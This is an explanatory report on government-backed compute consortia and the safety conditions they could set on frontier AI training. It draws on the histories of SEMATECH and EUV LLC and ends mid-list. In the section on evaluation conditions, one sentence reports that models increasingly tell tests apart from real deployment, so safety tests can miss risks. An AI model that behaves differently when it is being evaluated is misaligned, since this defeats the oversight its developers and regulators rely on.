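# Publicly anchored compute consortia and safety conditions on AI training

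## What a publicly anchored compute consortium is

A publicly anchored compute consortium is a group of firms, public bodies or states that shares a large amount of compute and depends on a government as owner, funder, landlord or main customer. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments have mostly gone into shared computing to help their own researchers and industries, and the European Union's call for AI "gigafactories" is an example. But whoever allocates scarce compute can also set conditions on its use, so a consortium could tell its members which models they may train on its machines, who must test those models and how well members must guard them against theft. It is much less clear that members would accept such conditions, or keep to them once they had the compute.

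### Training a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. In pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model on narrower material and reward good answers. This stage, called post-training, usually needs less compute and more human labour. The trained weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies that file has the model.

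The chips in a training run have to work as one machine. They exchange intermediate results all the time, so developers usually pack them into a single building or campus and join them with very fast networks. Engineers measure the job in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, came to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a developer has 100,000 of them and gets 40% of that speed in practice:

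5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

On 700,000 such chips the same run would take three weeks. That is roughly the capacity of Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which cost about $35 billion and which the AI company Anthropic uses. It ranks first among operating sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing. The whole city of San Diego draws about 800. (A site of this size can run many jobs at once, so its full capacity need not stand behind any one model.)

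Most of the expense is hardware. In an older study of training costs, Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

Even a rich buyer may have to wait for chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia and AMD, has been short of capacity throughout 2026. "Customer demand has outstripped what we can supply," its chairman, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October the company told investors that 2027 would be tighter still, according to a Korean report of the call (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). The shortage covers both the finest manufacturing processes and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia and Apple as the dominant customers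 for both. Memory is scarce too. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance that supply will match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

A consortium with chips already installed has something that members cannot easily buy elsewhere, but this advantage fades quickly, so the consortium has to keep building to keep its hold on frontier developers. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a site that set the record and then stopped growing would have about 30% of the record capacity after one year and 9% after two.

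### From compute to control over training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument that control of compute brings some control over training. Large clusters are easy to detect because they fill big buildings and draw enormous amounts of power. They are easy to measure because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain. The most important property for a consortium is that compute is excludable. Users must either have chips or rent them from someone who does, and whoever has the chips can cut a user off, most simply by disconnecting the chips from the network. Nobody can do this with published data or algorithms, because they are so easy to copy.

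Leading developers already depend on other companies in this way. According to Epoch AI's data on large sites, OpenAI uses the Stargate data centre at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, and Anthropic uses Amazon's site at New Carlisle. The owners could physically stop a training run, but their contracts determine whether they are allowed to and on what grounds.

The argument has several weak points, many of which Sastry and colleagues discuss. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but cannot show which model is training inside it. To find that out, the operator has to monitor its customers' work, which means some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and a small specialised model may be dangerous without needing a large cluster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two newer developments: distillation,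 in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and decentralised training, in which they spread the work over several data centres. Both reduce the need for a big central facility, though distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it requires a stronger model to copy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) bases four proposed institutions on access to chips and concedes that the case for them would be much weaker if distributed training or algorithms improved enough.

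A consortium has the most leverage over a developer before and during a training run. It loses most of that leverage once the developer leaves with the weights, and nobody can recall the weights if the developer publishes them. It keeps some because serving a popular model also takes thousands of chips, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. A developer that relies on one consortium for both training and serving has much more to lose than one that comes for a single run.

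### Four public roles

A government that owns the machines has the most direct control. It can ask applicants who they are and what they intend to train, keep records of what they run, and stop a job. The Dutch national supercomputer Snellius is a modest example. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the research council NWO judges large applications for computing time, while SURF, which operates the machine, handles small ones. Users can also get access in other ways, including contracts with institutions and co-investment in the infrastructure, so those who pay may not face the same gatekeeper as applicants who submit a proposal. An owner that is anxious to fill its machines will also be slow to turn people away. Developers trained the open language model BLOOM on the French public cluster Jean Zay at the centre's invitation, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration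 in Open Source AI* (2025) attributes such partnerships to mutual benefit, since the centres need somebody to stress-test and benchmark their hardware.

A funder pays for a facility, or for time on it, and leaves the operation to someone else. Before it pays, it can write conditions into the grant, such as reports, audits or limits on use. It has the most leverage while it still has instalments to pay. After that it depends on clawback, its right to recover money from a recipient who breaks the terms. Cloud companies often give research credits in exchange for a promise to publish, according to the same study of open models. This is a useful precedent for attaching terms to compute, although a duty to publish could conflict with a duty to keep weights secret.

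A government that provides public land, or a site with a power connection, becomes a landlord. The lease can specify fences, guards, who may enter and what the tenant may build, and it can give the government a right to inspect. Without that right, the government cannot see what the chips are computing. Eviction, its strongest penalty, is also hard to use, because removing a facility worth tens of billions of dollars would take years and hurt the region that wanted it.

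An anchor customer makes a facility worth building by promising to buy much of its capacity for a long time. It can set security standards and tests for the work it pays for, and it can refuse to renew. Terms that bind the facility's other customers are harder to get, and the best time to try is before construction, when lenders are still waiting for the government to sign. Governments often combine these roles, which can give them powers that one role alone would not. For example, a landlord that is also the main customer can use the purchase contract to ask for records that the lease does not cover.

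### How a consortium differs from a regulator

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes bodies by where their rules come from. A firm's owners set its rules, a regulator's rules come from statute, and in a commons the people affected by the rules help make them. A publicly anchored consortium can combine these sources, with a government dictating some terms as owner and members voting on the rest.

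A consortium's contract binds only those who sign it, and usually only for what they do on the consortium's machines, whereas a national regulator could set rules for every frontier developer in its territory. Belfield describes four things that such a regulator could require: notice of a large training run, information about security, reports on large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A company that stayed outside a consortium could try to rent compute elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

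A consortium does have some advantages. It can set conditions without a new law, it can ask for more than the law does, and its operator already runs the machines. Belfield also suggests an arrangement closer to regulation, in which governments let only companies that submit to oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A company would then gain very little by leaving a consortium, because the same condition would apply everywhere in the country. But that power would come from the state's authority over the chip market, which a consortium does not have on its own.

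### Three kinds of safety condition

A safety condition, as the term applies here, is something a user must do or accept in order to receive or keep compute.

**Access** conditions govern who may train what. For example, a member might have to submit a written case that a run above 10²⁶ FLOP is acceptably safe, and wait for approval before starting. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the US government of runs above the same threshold. In early 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with that much compute. Training Grok 4 took five times as much, so a long contract that sets a compute threshold needs a procedure for changing it.

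**Evaluation** conditions require tests during and after training. An outside institute might examine copies of the model that the developer saves at agreed points in the run, then test the finished model before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. A member could therefore pass every test in good faith and still release a dangerous model.

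**Security** conditions protect the model weights. A consortium might require members to meet one of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the research organisation RAND. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against states. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company yet met SL3. Security conditions suit a shared facility better than the other conditions do, because the operator can build much of the protection into the site. However, that protection no longer covers the weights if members may move them to another cloud to serve customers.

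### Five questions for every case

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed successfully for long periods. She found that the durable ones tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that rose with the offence and cheap ways to settle disputes. Garrido-Merchán applies her principles to AI. The fit is imperfect for compute, since Ostrom's users shared resources that were costly to fence off and a data centre has a locked door. Shutting somebody out is physically easy. The harder part is getting anyone to decide to do it, and five questions help to locate where that decision might fail:

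1. Who makes the rule, and can the members it binds block or rewrite it?
2. Who observes compliance? An operator with access to usage records can see far more than a funder who reads an annual report.
3. Who judges a breach? A board of members may be reluctant to punish a member whose fees it needs.
4. What can the consortium withdraw: the current run, next year's allocation, money or membership?
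5. What is the member's outside option, meaning what it could get by leaving?

A consortium could have an excellent rule on the security of weights, an operator that notices a breach, and an independent panel that confirms it, but a contract that lets the consortium withhold only next year's compute. If the offending member has already finished its model and signed with a commercial cloud provider, this penalty does it almost no harm. A member deciding whether to obey will compare the gain from a breach with the likely loss, so strong answers to four of the questions may not make up for a weak answer to the other.

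### Why compare chips and aircraft

No shared facility for frontier training has a long record, so the evidence has to come from industries with similar problems, such as semiconductors and aerospace. Their fixed costs are so high that rivals have sometimes chosen to share them, as American chipmakers did with government money in the consortium SEMATECH. The costs of frontier AI are rising toward that point too. Belfield calculates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which could be possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. In both older industries, governments paid part of the cost and treated the product as a matter of national security. Consortium members fought over shares of the work, and some left, so their disputes show which parties could impose terms on the others.

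The main difference is purpose. Most of the chip and aerospace consortia existed to develop or supply a technology, and very few to restrain its use. If a member of an aircraft programme neglects its part, it delays an aircraft it wants to sell, so it has its own reasons to do the work. But a compute consortium member may get a better model to market sooner by skipping a safety test. The older cases are therefore better evidence on money, control and exit than on whether a member would hold back a product it could build.

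## SEMATECH: government money and industry control

In the late 1970s Japan's trade ministry brought together five rival electronics companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, to work on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs many thousands of transistors onto one chip. The government paid part of the cost, and the companies lent engineers to a joint laboratory while still competing to sell chips. Scholars have since disagreed about how much the project achieved, but its reputation strongly influenced American policy. According to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang 2003), people in both countries believed that it had greatly advanced Japanese chipmakers, and the Americans partly copied its cooperative structure. The Americans had reason to worry about Japanese competition. Japan became the world's largest chip producer in 1985, and a Pentagon task force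 that compared 25 semiconductor products and processes put Japanese firms ahead in 12 of them and American firms in 5.

Fourteen American companies, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, responded by founding SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") in August 1987. It was a non-profit research corporation with a budget of about $200 million a year, half from its members and half from the government, with the Defense Department providing $100 million. SEMATECH was meant to improve the methods and machines for making chips, while its members continued to design and sell the chips themselves. American policymakers still use it as a model. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, for example, draws lessons from it for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body that grew out of a 2022 law.

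### What members signed

Each member owed dues of 1% of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the private half of the budget, or about $15 million. The minimum applied to firms with chip sales below $100 million, and the maximum to those with sales above about $1.5 billion. A firm that sold $20 million of chips would have paid 5% of its revenue, and one that sold $3 billion would have paid 0.5%.

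*The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (then the General Accounting Office), describes the participation agreement that members also signed. They promised full funding for the first four years and two years' notice before leaving. In return they could send engineers to SEMATECH's plant in Austin, Texas, usually for two years, and the number of places each member got depended broadly on how much it contributed. In September 1989 the plant had 181 of these assignees, between 3 and 27 from each company. Members benefited from SEMATECH mainly through them, because they took home what they had learned. SEMATECH agreed not to hire any of them permanently without the employer's consent.

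Members still kept some secrets from each other. AT&T lent SEMATECH the process for one of its memory chips so that the new plant would have something to make, but it considered the details proprietary, and SEMATECH could not share them with the other 13 companies.

Besides knowledge, SEMATECH could offer early access to equipment. At first, its contracts with toolmakers gave members a one-year exclusive right to buy new machines. In 1991 it reduced this to the right to order and receive them first, because the toolmakers needed to sell worldwide, including to the members' Japanese competitors. A company outside SEMATECH could then get the same machine after a short wait. A compute consortium that held the only large cluster with free capacity would have a much larger advantage.

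### What Congress required and what it withheld

Congress authorised the grants in December 1987. Under the statute, now in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015) chapter, the Defense Department and SEMATECH first had to sign a memorandum of understanding. SEMATECH needed a charter that all its members accepted and an annual operating plan developed in consultation with the Secretary of Defense and an advisory council. An independent commercial auditor had to report every year on whether SEMATECH had spent the federal money in line with the statute, the charter and the plan. Funding from all levels of government combined could not exceed 50% of the research cost.

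This last rule was simple to enforce. The Navy's research office in Austin released each federal instalment only after SEMATECH's accountant had certified how much the members had paid in. By 24 July 1989 the members had contributed about $143 million and the government $142 million. The rule worked well because an outsider could check the amount and a breach would have stopped the next payment automatically. A compute consortium could enforce some security conditions in this way, but probably not a condition that depends on judging whether a model is safe.

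In other respects Congress deliberately gave the department less power than it would have over an ordinary contractor. The memorandum did not count as a procurement contract, so the usual federal rules on contractors' cost data and accounting did not apply. The department could use SEMATECH's inventions as a member could, and pass them to defence contractors for military work, but it could not transfer them for commercial use. Exports of the technology came under ordinary export controls rather than the stricter law on arms. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), Congress also limited the department's power to change the research programme because it wanted industry to lead.

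The remaining checks covered only SEMATECH's own plans and spending. An auditor could discover that the consortium had misused a grant, but had no authority to examine how a member ran its factories. The equivalent in a compute consortium would be a rule that lets the government audit the data centre's accounts but gives it no information about what the members train there.

### DARPA's price for the first grant

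In April 1988 the Secretary of Defense gave oversight of SEMATECH to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term military research and already knew the chip industry. Under its first plan, SEMATECH would have spent more than 80% of its budget internally, mostly on building and running a model factory. DARPA objected that the plan lacked clear tasks and milestones and left too little for outside research. It did not sign the memorandum until SEMATECH promised a detailed operating plan and agreed to spend at least 20% of its budget on research by equipment makers, universities and federal laboratories. SEMATECH's board accepted the 20% minimum at its April meeting, and DARPA signed in May.

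DARPA had little formal power, but it got two changes by asking for them before it paid. Its position was limited by the statute, under which the Secretary "shall make grants" to SEMATECH, so DARPA could delay the money more easily than refuse it. Its demands were also fairly easy to accept, and SEMATECH never faced a condition that would have reduced its members' sales or delayed their products. DARPA's programme manager thought that the plans for 1989 and 1990 were much better than the first, and SEMATECH's chief administrative officer was pleased with the help and told GAO that DARPA had not tried to micromanage. By 1991 about 48% of the budget was going to outside research, more than twice what DARPA had asked for, because the members had found their own reasons to spend it there.

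Later threats to SEMATECH's funding were less convincing. In November 1989 a senator complained of reports that Administration officials wanted to cut or eliminate it, but a presidential adviser denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won't Try to Cut Sematech Funding, Adviser Says*. In 1992 DARPA proposed to pay SEMATECH $80 million in the next fiscal year and after that to put the money into projects DARPA chose, for which SEMATECH would have to compete with universities and individual companies. The armed services committees of both houses recommended another $100 million anyway, and a funding agency cannot credibly threaten to withdraw money that the legislature is likely to restore. Nobody had set criteria for when the funding should end, and GAO listed this among its lessons for future consortia.

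SEMATECH also had a public landlord, the state of Texas, which won the consortium in a competition among the states that had 12 finalist sites. Through its state university, Texas provided the land and an office building, converted a warehouse into most of a chip factory, and paid the first year's interest on construction bonds. The City of Austin added power facilities and waived fees. SEMATECH had many other sites to choose from, so it was in a better position than Texas to ask for concessions.

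### Who controlled the consortium

A body is captured when the interests it is meant to govern, or one dominant member, control its decisions. Congress had chosen industry control for SEMATECH from the start, so the more useful questions are which parts of the industry had that control and whether any outsider could overrule them.

Small chipmakers mostly stayed out. GAO interviewed executives at ten American semiconductor companies that had not joined, and most gave the minimum dues of $1 million as the main reason. They said they had received slight benefits at most from the research, though five of the ten thought SEMATECH was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership, but the president of VLSI Research, an industry analysis firm, warned that members would stop paying if outsiders could enjoy the same benefits.

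Foreign companies could not join SEMATECH. It turned away NEC in 1988, although NEC had a chip plant in the United States. The rule kept NEC out of SEMATECH's plant in Austin, but members were free to form any alliances they liked outside it. By 1990 AT&T was working with NEC on microcontrollers, and in 1992 Micron and NEC agreed to supply and market each other's memory chips. IBM, Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices also had Japanese partners.

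The main outside check was supposed to be the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH. Five of its 12 seats were for federal officials and seven were for presidential appointees, including one to represent small businesses. By November 1989, almost two years after the law created it, the council had never met. It had no quorum because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President any names. Officials said they feared the council would duplicate another new body, the National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors, which they were using to hear industry's views informally. That committee's chairman was the president of AT&T Bell Laboratories, whose parent company belonged to SEMATECH. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had issued the council's first annual report, which was written by a Commerce Department official and recommended another $100 million.

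SEMATECH told GAO that it did not oppose the council, but that each new overseer took up its managers' time. In 1993 Congress replaced the council with a 16-member Semiconductor Technology Council. Nine of the ten appointed seats went to chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers, and the tenth went to an academic. Unlike the old council, the new one had no seat reserved for small business. SEMATECH's federal funds paid for the new council's administrative support.

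GAO had no objection to industry leadership. It thought that companies knew their manufacturing weaknesses better than officials did, and that paying half the cost gave them a reason to spend the money well. This argument is good when everyone wants better machines, but much weaker when the body has to impose burdens on the companies that run it. A compute consortium that copied SEMATECH's board would rely on members to vote for limits on their own training runs, and its outside council might take years to assemble.

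### Money for suppliers and the loss of GCA

In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate some suppliers might not survive, and the chipmakers would come to depend on Japanese toolmakers. SEMATECH moved money from manufacturing methods to equipment projects and gave up its work on testing, assembly and packaging. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of the capacity of the factory it had built. The chipmakers wanted this change; the suppliers had one vote on the board and could not have forced it. The chipmakers' critics complained that many of the contracts went to large suppliers.

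GCA, a Massachusetts company, was the best-known of the suppliers that SEMATECH tried to save. It made steppers, the machines that project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer one small area at a time. GCA had once led the world market but had lost it to Nikon and Canon. SEMATECH paid for development work and tested GCA's machines, and the technology improved, but sales did not recover. Chipmakers that had already tuned their production lines to Japanese steppers had little reason to switch. GCA's owner, General Signal, failed to find a buyer and closed the company in 1993. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) had already warned that two projects with principal American suppliers were behind schedule and that those suppliers' prospects were unclear.

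SEMATECH could fund better equipment but could not make its members buy it. In June 1990, members approved guidelines called Partnering for Total Quality, which asked them to share plans and performance data with their American suppliers. Most members praised the guidelines, and 23 of the 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed said relations had improved. But the guidelines did not require members to buy anything, and each company kept choosing equipment based on its own costs and deadlines. Members cooperated readily on things that helped them all, but much less when it meant giving up a tool they preferred.

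### Three members leave

In January 1992 the press reported that LSI Logic was leaving and that two other companies might follow. Micron Technology and Harris did, which left 11 members. No member had withdrawn during the four years of committed funding, and the departures began almost as soon as those years ended, which suggests that the participation agreement had kept members from leaving while it lasted.

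Flamm and Wang say only that the three left "for a variety of reasons". The companies' main public complaint was that SEMATECH had drifted from its original purpose of developing manufacturing processes and was giving money to equipment companies. They also said that their own research was a better use of the funds. SEMATECH defended the change in its 1992 comments on GAO's draft lessons, citing it as proof that a consortium needs flexibility. Its officials also proposed that federal support continue until one of the *largest* members withdrew because it was no longer getting enough out of SEMATECH, a test under which the loss of LSI Logic and Micron hardly counted.

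Members gave up little by leaving. They lost their staff placements and their priority access to new equipment, but they stopped paying dues and kept everything their engineers had brought back. The two-year notice requirement could slow an exit but could not undo what a member had already gained. For the same reason, a compute consortium's exit terms would have to cover model weights as well as future dues.

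### The campaign for cleaner chips

The closest SEMATECH came to a safety condition was a campaign to make chipmaking less toxic. Factories used poisonous gases such as arsine and phosphine, and some of their solvents had harmed workers' reproductive health. SEMATECH needed Congress to reauthorise its funding in 1992. The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, used this opportunity to ask Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of the consortium, with its own line in the budget.

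SEMATECH was already doing some of this work. By 1989 it had an advisory board on environmental safety, had demonstrated a way to clean and reuse acids, and had replaced arsine gas in some uses with solid arsenic, which is easier to contain. It was less open with outsiders, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*. After a meeting in August 1991, the campaigners asked which dangerous substances SEMATECH used and how it planned to eliminate them, but got no answer. In September a local organiser criticised SEMATECH in the press, and SEMATECH wrote that it would not continue the dialogue. In November the campaigners published letters to two influential congressmen, and on the same day SEMATECH wrote again that it was "open to constructive dialogue". By January it had still not sent a list of the substances.

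The campaigners admitted that they had little influence in Congress, but SEMATECH had a funding vote coming up, and the loss of LSI Logic had already damaged its image. The prospect of a funding fight may have made SEMATECH more polite, but it did not get the campaigners the information.

Congress did not grant the first demand. The statute still gives SEMATECH's programme only two purposes: researching advanced manufacturing techniques and using that expertise to make a variety of chips. The record of amendments up to 2015 shows no change to either.

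The evidence on the second demand, money, is less clear. Supporters of the campaign later credited it with a set-aside of about $10 million from SEMATECH's federal funds, but the passages on research funding in two 1992 acts do not confirm this. In U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-396* (1992), the defence appropriations act for fiscal year 1993, the paragraph on research by defence agencies reserves $25 million for electric vehicles and smaller sums for more than a dozen universities and colleges, but nothing for cleaner chips. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993* (1992) sets aside $200 million for a general military programme of environmental research, but its provisions on research budgets do not mention SEMATECH. These omissions do not rule out the set-aside, because the appropriations paragraph also omits SEMATECH's own grant, which committees in both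 houses had supported. Congress must have directed that money in some other way. It often does so in committee reports, which agencies usually follow although they are not law.

The work continued at a research centre for environmentally benign semiconductor manufacturing, which opened at the University of Arizona in April 1996. Semiconductor Digest reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the chip industry's own research body and SEMATECH helped pay for it. In an announcement that month, NSF (1996) noted that most chipmakers had *voluntarily* stopped using ethylene-based glycol ethers, a group of toxic solvents.

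The campaigners wanted SEMATECH to study cleaner processes and spread them through the industry. This was weaker than a safety condition, because even if they had fully succeeded, a member could have kept using a dangerous solvent without losing its place. The equivalent in a compute consortium would be a fixed share of the budget for safety research, which members could accept without changing their own models. SEMATECH's history has no example of a rule that made membership depend on how safely a company ran its own plants.

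### Did SEMATECH change what members spent?

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow published the best-known estimate of SEMATECH's effects in 1996. They considered two explanations for why firms had joined, though they did not test either one directly. Under the commitment hypothesis, members promised each other to pay for research that also benefits competitors and that no company would fund alone, so their spending on research and development (R&D) should rise by up to 1% of sales. Under the sharing hypothesis, members pooled work that each would otherwise have done separately, so their R&D spending should fall.

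Irwin and Klenow followed 71 companies from 1971 to 1993 and compared members with non-members, before and after SEMATECH began. In simplified form, their model was:

R&D/sales this year = company effect + year effect + *r* × (R&D/sales last year) + *s* × membership

The model accounts for a firm's age, and its company effect and year effect account for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected the whole industry at once. Membership is 1 in the years when a firm belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so *s* measures how far membership shifted the ratio of R&D to sales. When Irwin and Klenow gave larger firms more weight, *s* was about −1.5 percentage points, so a company that would have spent 12% of its sales on R&D spent about 10.5%. They concluded that sharing was the better explanation, and that it didn't justify a government subsidy because companies already have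 every incentive to save money together.

Flamm and Wang obtained part of the data and found serious problems. The published article had switched the results for two measures of R&D. It also gave an unweighted estimate of −1.04 points that should have been −0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors, and only six had ever belonged to SEMATECH. The model also included the previous year's ratio, which biases the estimates in a model of this kind when the data cover few years.

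They also rejected the inference about subsidies. Suppose two companies must each complete three preliminary projects before starting on their own products, and neither expects to earn enough to justify the expense. If they share the preliminary work, each pays half and both may go ahead, which would increase total research. Even when sharing reduces spending, the companies may learn just as much for less money, which is good for society. A fall in R&D therefore cannot show whether the public money was well spent.

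Flamm and Wang then ran the model again. With the original data, but only for companies that manufactured integrated circuits, the weighted estimate was still −1.5 points. Because about a third of each year's ratio carried over into the next, the long-run effect was larger:

*s* ÷ (1 − *r*) = −1.52 ÷ (1 − 0.34) ≈ −2.3 percentage points

Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, hoping to make the estimates more precise, but the estimates became less precise. For the large, broad-based chipmakers alone, the long-run effect was −8.7 points with weighting and +2.3 without it. Methods that dealt with the statistical bias left margins of error too wide to establish any effect. They cautiously concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' R&D somewhat, and that the model was too crude for them to say much more.

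Share prices offer some evidence of who benefited from SEMATECH. In a doctoral study that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan looked at how they moved after SEMATECH announced technical results. Companies that both made chips and built them into their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained noticeably, while specialist chipmakers such as Intel gained little. There were also signs that some non-members gained, which would mean that companies could benefit from part of SEMATECH's output without accepting any of its rules.

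Flamm and Wang regard what happened after the subsidy stopped as the only certain evidence. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal year 1996, and the members then paid more than they had before, so they clearly thought SEMATECH was worth the money. The government no longer had a grant to attach conditions to. SEMATECH had begun working with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers in 1995, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH. Five of its 13 members were soon foreign companies, so the nationality rule that had kept NEC out ended only a few years after the public funding.

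## EUV LLC and the CHIPS Act: conditions on chip technology and subsidies

In 1997, a group of chipmakers led by Intel set up EUV LLC to pay for work on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at three federal laboratories, whereas SEMATECH had received government money. Lithography machines, such as GCA's steppers, print circuit patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the most advanced earlier machines. Air and glass both absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes how the Dutch company ASML became the only seller of these machines, which are needed to make all of today's most advanced AI chips. American laboratories did much of the early research, and American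 officials tried to ensure that American factories would benefit from it.

### What the government brought to the deal

The Energy Department's laboratories had worked on EUV technology since the late 1980s. When budget cuts ended the department's programme in the mid-1990s, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In March 1997 Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), acting through EUV LLC, signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia laboratories. The companies promised $250 million over three years to cover all of the laboratories' costs on the project. The government therefore contributed the earlier research and the work of more than 100 of its scientists.

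In return, EUV LLC received the rights to all the intellectual property from the project, while the Energy Department could use it for defence without paying royalties. The department's standard agreement for such projects also gave it "march-in rights", according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report written for Congress. These rights allowed the department to make a company license an invention to somebody else in exceptional circumstances, such as a health emergency or a failure to comply with the agreement.

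The law also required laboratories to prefer partners that would manufacture "substantially in the United States". But under the standard agreement, a partner that could not promise this could offer other economic benefits instead, including American jobs, investment in American plants, or royalties from foreign licences. EUV LLC's agreement contained a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which VerWey summarises as a commitment to use the results to support American manufacturing. Officials would have struggled to prove that a company had broken such a flexible requirement.

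### Keeping Nikon out

None of the three chipmakers built lithography machines, so they needed a toolmaker to turn the research into a product. Nikon had 50% of the world market at the time, Canon 29% and ASML 10%, while the American firms together had less than 10%. Intel wanted to work with Nikon and ASML. In October 1997 four House Democrats objected in a letter that foreign manufacturers would be the main beneficiaries besides Intel. The American Institute of Physics quoted the letter in its policy news. Art Zafiropoulo, president of the American toolmaker Ultratech Stepper, predicted that giving the work to foreign companies would begin the "ultimate destruction" of the American lithography business.

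Federico Peña, the Energy Secretary, replied that American companies could get licences on equal terms and that any foreign licensee would have to manufacture in the United States "in the first two years of the program". Dunn reported this at the time in *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*, along with a plan to deliver the first machines only to EUV LLC's members. Peña's wording left it unclear when the two years began. If they began with the research, the requirement would have expired around 1999, long before anyone had a machine to sell.

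Supporters of the agreement argued that the chipmakers were paying for the research and should be free to choose the best supplier. Dunn expected them to get their way, because "money confers the right to make choices". But the government still controlled the laboratories' earlier work and refused to share it with Japanese toolmakers. By July 1998, Nikon and Canon were no longer involved, according to Physics Today (1998). Intel had meanwhile licensed the technology to Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a small American toolmaker, and said it would license it to Ultratech too. The Commerce Department held a forum on a possible wider consortium of American companies.

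This restriction was easy to enforce because Nikon needed a licence it did not yet have. The government did not need to inspect Nikon's factories or recover any money, and Nikon had nothing to gain by making promises and breaking them later. The restriction's effect on competition is harder to judge. The former head of EUV LLC wrote that shutting out Japanese suppliers "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment" for EUV. However, Nikon and Canon did their own EUV research with financial support from the Japanese government, and Nikon spent years on a rival method that used electron beams. In 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to encourage it to commit to EUV. Nikon planned to ship two EUV machines in 2007 but gave up in 2011 as costs rose. Access to the American research might have helped Nikon, but the exclusion alone does not explain why ASML ended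 up without a competitor.

### ASML's promises

ASML was also foreign, but it alarmed Congress less because it was Dutch and had a small market share. In June 1999 ASML signed a contract to take part in the programme, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999). EUV LLC had originally been open only to new American members, at a minimum price of $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). In May 2000 it accepted the German chipmaker Infineon, which had offered $10 million, and the Commerce Department objected without success. Photonics Online's *Infineon Joins EUV LLC Consortium for Advanced Lithography Development* (2000) described Infineon as the consortium's first European member. The nationality rule was therefore negotiable for companies the existing members wanted.

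VerWey lists three promises that ASML made in exchange for its place:

- It would build a factory in the United States comparable in scale to its Dutch one.
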